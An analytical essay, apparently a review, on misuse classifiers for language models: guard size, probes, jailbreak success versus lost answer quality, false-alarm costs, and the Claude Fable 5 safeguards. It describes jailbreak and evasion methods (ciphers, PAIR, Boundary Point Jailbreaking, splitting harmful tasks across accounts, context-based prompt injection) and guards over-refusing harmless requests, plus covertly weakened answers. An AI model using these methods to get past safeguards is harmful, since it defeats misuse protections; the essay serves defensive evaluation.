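The researchers ran the guard for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries and used about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

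The final system certainly uses much less compute, but it may not be more robust. Its one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the 1.87 per 100,000 found for the separate guards. It also refused slightly more real traffic than the exchange classifier, which refused 0.038%.

### Large general models and small specialized guards

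The clearest evidence on guard size comes from comparing guards trained on the same data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained models of five sizes on the same 70,000 prompts to detect requests about biological weapons. Larger models detected more unfamiliar attacks at low false positive rates. Retraining only the last layer of the largest model worked about as well as training a separate guard that needs a quarter of that model's computation. A linear probe matched a guard that needs about 2% of that model's computation. The attackers had not targeted these guards, so the guards' robustness to adaptive attacks is unknown.

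*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests from early 2025 that compared small commercial guards with leading general language models. When simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, the language models detected misuse better overall than products such as LLM Guard, Prompt Guard and LangKit. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Like Granite Guardian, several products flagged harmless questions written in known jailbreak templates.

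The same general models often answered questions that they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classifications were inconsistent with its responses on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. Asking a model to classify a request therefore uses knowledge that may not affect its answers. This gives guards an advantage unrelated to information loss.

Critics of the test object that a guard as large as the generator would roughly double running costs. They also suspect that the harmless prompts were too easy to reveal how often general models raise false alarms. Companies keep the sizes of most of these models secret, so the test cannot show how much size matters. One commenter cites another study in which general models beat specialized guards of similar size, which suggests that broad training also contributes.

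A small classifier, such as a probe, can compete with a large one if a large model does most of the computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Consulting Flash on the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of these methods reduced the success of adaptive attacks by much.

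*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a specialized probe. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a generator with 501 billion parameters. The researchers divided recorded agent sessions into short passages and set each guard to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

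The probe had two advantages in this test. It had trained on more than a million labeled passages, and the same automated procedure produced both those labels and the test's correct answers. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other general models separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe did at false positive rates below 10%. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

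With the same training, a larger model makes a better guard. A small classifier can outperform general models on the kind of data it was built for, especially if it uses a large model's activations, but general models handle unfamiliar requests better.

### Surface form, context and computing power

These results are consistent with the earlier gains from masking and rewording, because the guard loses different information in each case. Masking and rewording change a text's exact words and characters, which an attack string usually depends on but the harm in a request usually doesn't. Removing the prompt takes away context, and some answers are harmful only because of the prompt they respond to.

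A probe also loses context when it averages its scores over a whole conversation, because the average doesn't show where the harmful words are. If 20 harmful tokens score 1 and 19,980 others score 0, the average is 0.001, which looks harmless. In the tests of guards that shared their training data, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate guard. The same probe did much better when it used the highest value of a moving average. Kramár and colleagues likewise got better results on long prompts by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all tokens.

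An exchange classifier could still read reworded text, but the paraphraser would have to reword the prompt and the answer together. Otherwise it might replace a code word with one phrase in the prompt and another in the answer, and the guard could not connect the two. To separate the effect of rewording from the effect of seeing the prompt, a researcher could test one guard on answers alone and on full exchanges, each in original and reworded form. None of these studies makes that comparison.

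Rewording text before the guard reads it can also add computation. When a paraphraser decodes Morse code, the guard benefits more from the decoding than from any loss of detail. A fair test would give the guard that reads the original text the same amount of extra computation.

A probe has plenty of context and computing power, but any attack string in the prompt affects the activations it reads. A separate guard that reads reworded text might catch attacks that fool the probe, but in a cascade it would receive only the exchanges the probe had already flagged. Running it on every exchange would solve this problem but eliminate most of the cascade's compute savings.

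## The attacker also needs useful output

Someone who alters a picture to make a classifier mislabel it succeeds as soon as the label changes. To get a language model's help with a cyberattack, however, an attacker must get the request past the guard and the generator's refusal training, and the generator must then understand the request and answer it correctly. A disguise that hides the request from the guard may also confuse the generator.

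Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disguised request passes the guard 60% of the time, the generator complies with 80% of the requests it receives, and 25% of its compliant answers are correct. The attacker then gets useful help from 12% of attempts, but a test that counts every compliant answer as a success would give a success rate of 48%.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the need for useful output makes a successful jailbreak harder to define than a wrong label. They add that attackers don't have to preserve the generator's general abilities. For example, someone who wants malware doesn't care if the jailbreak ruins the model's poetry.

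### Answers that comply but do not help

Many early tests counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the replies they got were vacuous or incoherent. They therefore had a judge model score replies by the formula

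score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but contains nothing useful scores zero, the same as a refusal. On 1,361 replies that people also rated, this score was higher than the human ratings by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.48 for a method that just searched for refusal phrases.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they ran two experiments in which refusals could not affect the result. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other tests tended to produce worse answers.

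Most of the 37 jailbreaks also scored poorly on forbidden requests to ordinary models, and none scored above 0.74 on any of the three models tested. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. But that choice relied on the judge's scores, and a real attacker would have to recognize the best answer without them.

Later evaluations check correctness more closely. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reports that many apparent jailbreaks produce made-up answers, and *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates unhelpful and incorrect replies from successful ones. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts instructions as a success only if they are relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and sufficiently complete.

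### The jailbreak tax

Checking whether a bomb design would work is difficult and dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instead made models refuse biology and math questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and graded the results. They produced the refusals in three ways:

- an instruction not to answer questions on the topic;
- further training on examples of refusals;
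- math problems reworded to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1, in sizes from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model. JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers, so refusals do not count toward the tax.

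The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Retraining the model to answer again and filling the prompt with many examples of compliance both reduced accuracy very little. The highest taxes came from PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems, so a tax of 91% leaves it solving about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the similar attack TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

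A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. The tax was not consistently higher on harder problems, and the largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

PAIR was among the most effective jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' tests, which used open-ended requests. A model can still write a useful phishing email when the request is loosely reworded, but it can't correctly solve a math problem when the rewording drops a number. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because TAP also had a high jailbreak tax even though Nikolić and colleagues told its rewriting model to preserve the core of each question.

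### Two attacks on Claude Opus 4

Cunningham and colleagues measured the same kind of loss for two attacks that split a request into scattered pieces and disguise the answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, compared with 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Since guessing would give 25%, the first attack left about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half.

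The loss differed by 17 percentage points between two attacks in the same style. The researchers take this as a warning that the loss depends heavily on the attack's design, and that attackers can probably find designs that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's guards may also have looked more robust because the attacks made the generator's answers worse. In the company's paid tests, an attack that got past the guard still counted as a failure if the answers lost more than half of their detail. The same guard could do worse with a generator that gives better answers to disguised requests.

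### Do stronger generators lose less?

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless questions from five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy on three of the benchmarks, with accuracy under jailbreaks averaged over all the jailbreaks.

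| Model | Biology facts: normal | Jailbroken | GPQA Diamond: normal | Jailbroken | Planning DNA cloning: normal | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% | 57.6% | 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, long reasoning | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

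Accuracy fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology facts. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more.

Much of the improvement in stronger models comes from reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. A cipher preserves every detail of a question, so a more capable model can recover it. But if a rewriting model drops a detail, no generator can reliably restore it. This may explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, since the attacks that made answers least useful in their study used a rewriting model. None of the 28 newer attacks did.

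The newer results may overstate how much of a model's capability real attackers keep. All the questions were multiple-choice, and five of the ten prompting methods listed the possible answers in plain text in a second message. An attacker looking for an unknown answer has no such list. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current guards, so the average loss is weak evidence about the few that get through.

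### Attacks that leave the request intact

The most effective attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was also among those that reduced the generator's accuracy least. The attack, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, automatically searches for text to put in front of a request, using only the system's visible responses. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's deployed guard 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the generator, and reduced the generator's accuracy by less than 5%. A complex number cipher got past the guard 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third.

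Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text changes the guard's verdict without altering the question, so the generator can ignore it. Across 135 versions of the text, how well it fooled the guard was essentially uncorrelated with the generator's accuracy. The researchers advise developers not to rely on a loss of output quality when arguing that a model is safe to release.

A guard that reads a masked or reworded copy might catch such an attack, because the request remains in plain words. The study did not test this.

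A request that appears to have an honest purpose can also get through without reducing the quality of the output, because the generator has nothing to decode. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs.

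### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

An attacker can also split a task into questions that are reasonable for the guard to allow. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a weak model divides the task, a strong guarded model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. The prompts contain no jailbreak, so the strong model answers at full quality. The method helped attackers more with biology questions than with cybersecurity questions.

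*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to 253 harmful tasks for agents, each divided into six parts on average. The researchers designed the parts so that none would contain both a capability and the details that make its use harmful. They checked the result with three guards that saw each part on its own.

An attacker who splits a task into separate requests has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. A weak model doing this for the attacker may fail when the parts depend closely on each other. A guard that remembers all of a user's requests could recognize the larger task, but the attacker may spread them over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that if harmless users' requests also come from accounts the guard cannot connect, stronger protection necessarily blocks more of those requests.

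### Agents that need to take only one action

An attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent may not need a written answer. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), attacks that tricked web agents into granting excessive permissions succeeded 80.9% of the time on average. The agents themselves refused some open requests for sensitive data but often did not refuse harmful actions that looked like a normal step in the task.

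Longer attacks are harder to complete. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Agents began to follow the instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". *AgentDojo* (2024) describes an attack that required an agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information. It never succeeded, because the agents often did only one of the two.

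These agents are old, and more capable ones should finish more of what they start. Adaptive attacks usually succeeded in the pop-up tests described earlier, where the attacker needed only a single click.

A hijacking attempt can get past a classifier without a disguise that would confuse the agent. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that injection classifiers do about as well as guessing when an attack manipulates the context instead of using typical phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

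### Goals that require a capable generator

If a jailbreak lowers the quality of a model's output, that deters an attacker only if the jailbroken model becomes worse than the alternatives. On GPQA Diamond, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged 87.3%, more than Opus 4.5 scored without any attack. An attacker can also switch to a strong model with weaker guards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimates that finding a reusable jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and would cost more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

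The attacker's ability to check answers matters too. Someone who asks for attack code can run it and try again if it fails. If 8% of answers work and attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one working answer, though each attempt risks alerting the provider. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may not discover an error until the experiment fails.

Small losses in accuracy also compound over a long task. If a procedure has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 60% of the time. At 85% per step, that falls to about 20%.

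| Attacker's goal | What the generator has to do | How much lost quality helps the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Get a forbidden picture past a filter | Nothing | Not at all |
| Get an offensive reply | Comply | Very little |
| Make an agent click or send something | Take a simple action | Little |
| Learn a single fact | Recall it | Little with a strong generator |
| Get attack code that the attacker can test | Succeed once in several attempts | Somewhat |
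| Get a long procedure that the attacker cannot check | Get every important step right | Most |

A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the last row. They applied nine jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as it carried out long biology research tasks. The model's scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. But the agent often reverted to plain text when it was supposed to use a cipher, and the researchers had not optimized the jailbreaks for agents. Attackers may be able to close much of this gap quickly. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

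## What a guard's false alarms cost users

When a guard blocks a harmless request, the user loses the generator's answer, however good it would have been. Guards therefore affect the quality of what users receive even though they write nothing themselves, contrary to an assumption behind the argument for blurring or rewording a guard's input.

Let f be the guard's false positive rate, q(G) the average quality of the generator's answers to harmless requests, and q₀ the average quality of what users get after a false alarm. If the flagged requests are otherwise typical, harmless users receive an average quality of

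(1 − f)·q(G) + f·q₀.

False alarms lower the average quality of responses to harmless requests by f·(q(G) − q₀), where f is the guard's false alarm rate, q(G) is the quality of the generator's responses, and q₀ is the quality of what users receive when the guard blocks a request. With a plain refusal, q₀ is zero. A transformation that makes the guard raise more false alarms increases f and so lowers the quality of the whole system, even though the generator still reads the original request.

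### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and the guard catches nine of them. The table shows how the guard's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on its false positive rate. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Chance of a false alarm in 20 harmless exchanges |
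|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.24% | 7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 18% |

Anthropic's final two-stage system flagged about 0.05% of real queries, and the company's first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Precision is low even at such rates because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a share π of exchanges is harmful and the guard catches a share r of those, then

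precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Catching all ten harmful exchanges instead of nine would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half its alarms to be correct, the guard could flag only about nine harmless exchanges in a million.

A guard with 1.8% precision can still be useful for choosing which exchanges to check again, because harmful exchanges are about 1,800 times as common among its alarms as in the traffic as a whole. But its alarms alone don't justify suspending accounts, since about 98% of the suspended users would be innocent.

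Suppose that masking its copy of each request lets the guard catch the tenth harmful exchange but raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. The provider would block 9,500 more harmless exchanges to stop one more harmful one. This is worthwhile only if a missed harmful exchange does more damage than 9,500 lost answers. A developer might accept that tradeoff to prevent help with a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to prevent an insult.

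In a cascade, a second guard would recheck the original text whenever the masked guard raised an alarm, which could spare users most of these false alarms. But an attack string in the original text could fool the second guard, which would cancel the benefit of masking.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If biologists send 5,000 of the million exchanges and all 500 false alarms fall on them, the guard wrongly blocks one in ten of their exchanges.

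### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The guards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). At the time, Anthropic's own apps rerouted flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its guards to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

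The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requests scoring above 0.6 are dangerous, but the guard blocks everything above 0.3. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 would take a dangerous request from 0.7 to 0.5, and the guard would still block it. The same disguise would get a request with a score of 0.4 past the guard, but that request is probably harmless. The margin protects in a similar way to a certified radius, but without the proof. However, the guard also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

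At launch, Anthropic reported that the guards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, so it does not give the false positive rate. But most of the affected users were probably harmless. If the guards triggered in 4% of a million sessions, 1,000 attackers with one session each would account for only 2.5% of the 40,000 sessions affected.

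The average also gives little indication of what users in the guarded fields experience. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests, mostly on science questions.

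Users soon complained about false alarms on simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Claude Fable 5 launched, though the same question soon got a normal answer. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the biology and cybersecurity filters seemed "quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, but he accepted Anthropic's right to use them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These reports show what kinds of harmless request the guards blocked, but not how often they did so.

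False alarms also make extra work for developers who build on the model. Willison (2026) noted in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the guards triggered often enough for Anthropic to add new ways for software to handle a block.

### The June bypass and later revisions

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

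Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Willison also regarded the prompts as defensive.

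Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier and restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms. The 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who changes the method. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the company's figure without independently confirming it.

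If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, the new classifier directly prevented little harm, and programmers lost some help with ordinary work. A developer under pressure from a government may still prefer this outcome, because a publicized bypass is easier to count than thousands of small interruptions.

In August, Anthropic reduced the guard's false alarms in biology. It rewrote the rules it uses to generate the guard's training data, describing harmless uses in more detail. After outside and internal experts commented on the changes, it retrained the guard. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

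The 85% is a relative reduction in all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many remained or what share were mistaken. A developer could get the same reduction by raising the threshold and missing more harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the new guard still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no miss rate with the announcement.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5 has. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. In an internal test, an automated attacker could send up to 400 messages per task and return to an earlier point after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Similar resistance with fewer false positives suggests that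 the newer guard is better at separating harmful from harmless requests, although the generator had also changed.

The company's figures are easy to misread for two reasons. First, the system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". That definition may exclude harmless requests that the guard blocks on purpose as part of the safety margin, although Anthropic's August announcement does call such blocks false positives. Second, the card reports that Fable 5.1 needlessly refused 0% of harmless requests through the developer interface and 0.34% on Anthropic's website, but Anthropic ran those tests without the additional production safeguards, so they measure only the generator's own refusals.

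Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the current models. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs that the company had recently expanded.

### When harmless and harmful requests use the same words

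Retraining can correct a guard that mistakes a question about protein for one about weapons, but it can't help the guard tell apart two users who send the same text for different purposes. Requests that can serve good or bad ends are called dual-use. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a vaccine laboratory and an attacker may ask the same question about growing it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure.

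Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about growing a virus and one of them intends harm. A guard that reads only the text can block them all and cause 999 false alarms, or allow them all and miss the attacker. If it blocks half at random, it causes about 500 false alarms and still misses the attacker half the time. Blurring, masking or rewording the text cannot help, because the text contains no evidence about who intends harm and, by the data-processing inequality, processing it cannot add any.

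A transformation can also make a clear request ambiguous. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its guard blocks the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. If a paraphraser shortened both requests to "find the security flaws in this program", it would remove this distinction, and the guard would have to block both or allow both.

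Even details like these only roughly indicate a user's purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that some people look for flaws in compiled programs for innocent reasons. An attacker who knows which details the guard relies on can also imitate a harmless user. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous biology work as ordinary research.

The ambiguity also helps attackers who split a harmful task into harmless parts. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known exploits. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, though in each one a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The guard blocked requests that openly stated the objective, but to block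 the individual requests in these ten sessions, it would also have had to block programmers repairing their own software.

Verification programs help because they add evidence that the text does not contain. If V is what a provider learns by checking who the user is, then

I(Y; X, V) ≥ I(Y; X),

where Y is the true class of the request and X is its text. The data-processing inequality places no limit on this gain, because V does not come from X. If the vaccine laboratory is verified and the attacker is not, the provider can treat the same question differently. This does nothing for harmless users who have not applied, and a verified user may still misuse the model.

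### Refusing, falling back and rewriting

When harmless and harmful requests look alike, a developer can still make false alarms less disruptive for users, for example by passing blocked requests to another model. In Vals AI's tests on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with fallback to Opus 4.8, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions after the guard stopped Fable 5 from answering them.

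Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing lets a developer run a stricter guard with the same loss to users. If the weaker model's answers are 90% as useful as the stronger model's, a harmless user loses a tenth as much from a fallback as from a refusal. Users then lose as much from a false positive rate of 0.5% with fallback as from a rate of 0.05% with refusal. The developer therefore has more room to use a transformation that adds errors to the guard.

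The weaker model is likely to fall further behind on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When the guard diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the fallback's effect exactly. Drug developers may lose the most, because they may need abilities that the fallback model lacks. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

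Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model cannot give an attacker much help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its guards is about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.8, because the guards send nearly all such tasks to Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers the guard still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 does not refuse. In the Amazon case, where weaker models could do the same work, a fallback would have withheld very little.

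Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 give weaker answers, without notice, to requests about developing the most advanced AI models, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that after a backlash from researchers, the company made these interventions visible the day after the launch and apologized. Without a notice, users may rely on a weakened answer when they could have rephrased the question or tried another model. Even rare hidden interventions also give users a reason to doubt ordinary answers.

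A developer can also rewrite only the part of the generator's answer that caused the alarm. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares this with blocking on 1,250 conversations about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and reports a similar test on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection. An answer counts as useful if it reaches the user, is harmless and is relevant to the prompt. The percentages are shares of all prompts.

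| Arrangement | 1,250 conversations: useful | Harmful answers shown | ToxicChat: useful | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged prompts | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Block flagged answers | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Block flagged prompts and answers | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Rewrite flagged answers | 95.0% | 2.40% | 96.0% | 0.62% |

In the 1,250 conversations, checking prompts as well as answers prevented 18 more harmful answers than checking answers alone, but it also removed 498 more useful ones, or about 28 for each harmful answer prevented. The generator would have handled most harmful prompts safely anyway, so blocking them in advance often prevented no harm.

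The way Hu and colleagues count useful answers makes the harm false alarms do to users look greater. They count a refusal from the generator as useful if it responds to the user's request, but they never count the guard's standard block message as useful. So when the guard blocks a harmful prompt that the generator would have politely refused, the system loses a "useful" answer even though no user with a harmless request is worse off.

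Base rates also affect the precision of a guard that reads answers. Without any guard, 46 of the 1,250 answers were harmful. The guard flagged 120 answers, but only 16 were harmful, a precision of 13%. The other 104 were harmless and relevant. Annotators had deliberately included many harmful prompts, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

After rewriting, 117 of the 120 flagged answers passed the guard's check, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. For each flagged answer, a probe classified the user's intent and the topic, and a small language model then wrote a new answer. The same guard checked the new answer once and blocked it if it still looked harmful. The 30 harmful answers that the guard had missed still reached users, because the system rewrites only what the guard flags.

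A rewritten answer may still give the user much less than the original. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewrites and found that 72 were refusals adapted to the request, averaging 61 words where the originals had averaged 326. The other 37 kept real content but fell from an average of 382 words to 248. Some answers on topics close to self-harm lost information about where to get help in a crisis. The 109 rewrites were not a representative sample, so the share of refusals among all rewrites may differ.

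For dual-use requests, a rewriter could keep the general explanation and leave out the dangerous steps. But a vaccine researcher may need those steps, so the rewritten answer could be less useful than a complete answer from a weaker model. The study did not cover weapons or cyberattacks, and annotators wrote the 1,250 prompts without trying to defeat the rewriter. An attacker might get the rewriter to word a harmful answer so that the guard accepts it.

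Rewriting also delays the answer. In the main test, the probe and the small model took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 13.8 seconds when a large language model did the classifying. These times do not include the guard's checks. The system also has to either hold back each answer until the guard has checked it or withdraw text the user has already seen. For an agent, a check on the finished response may come too late, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.
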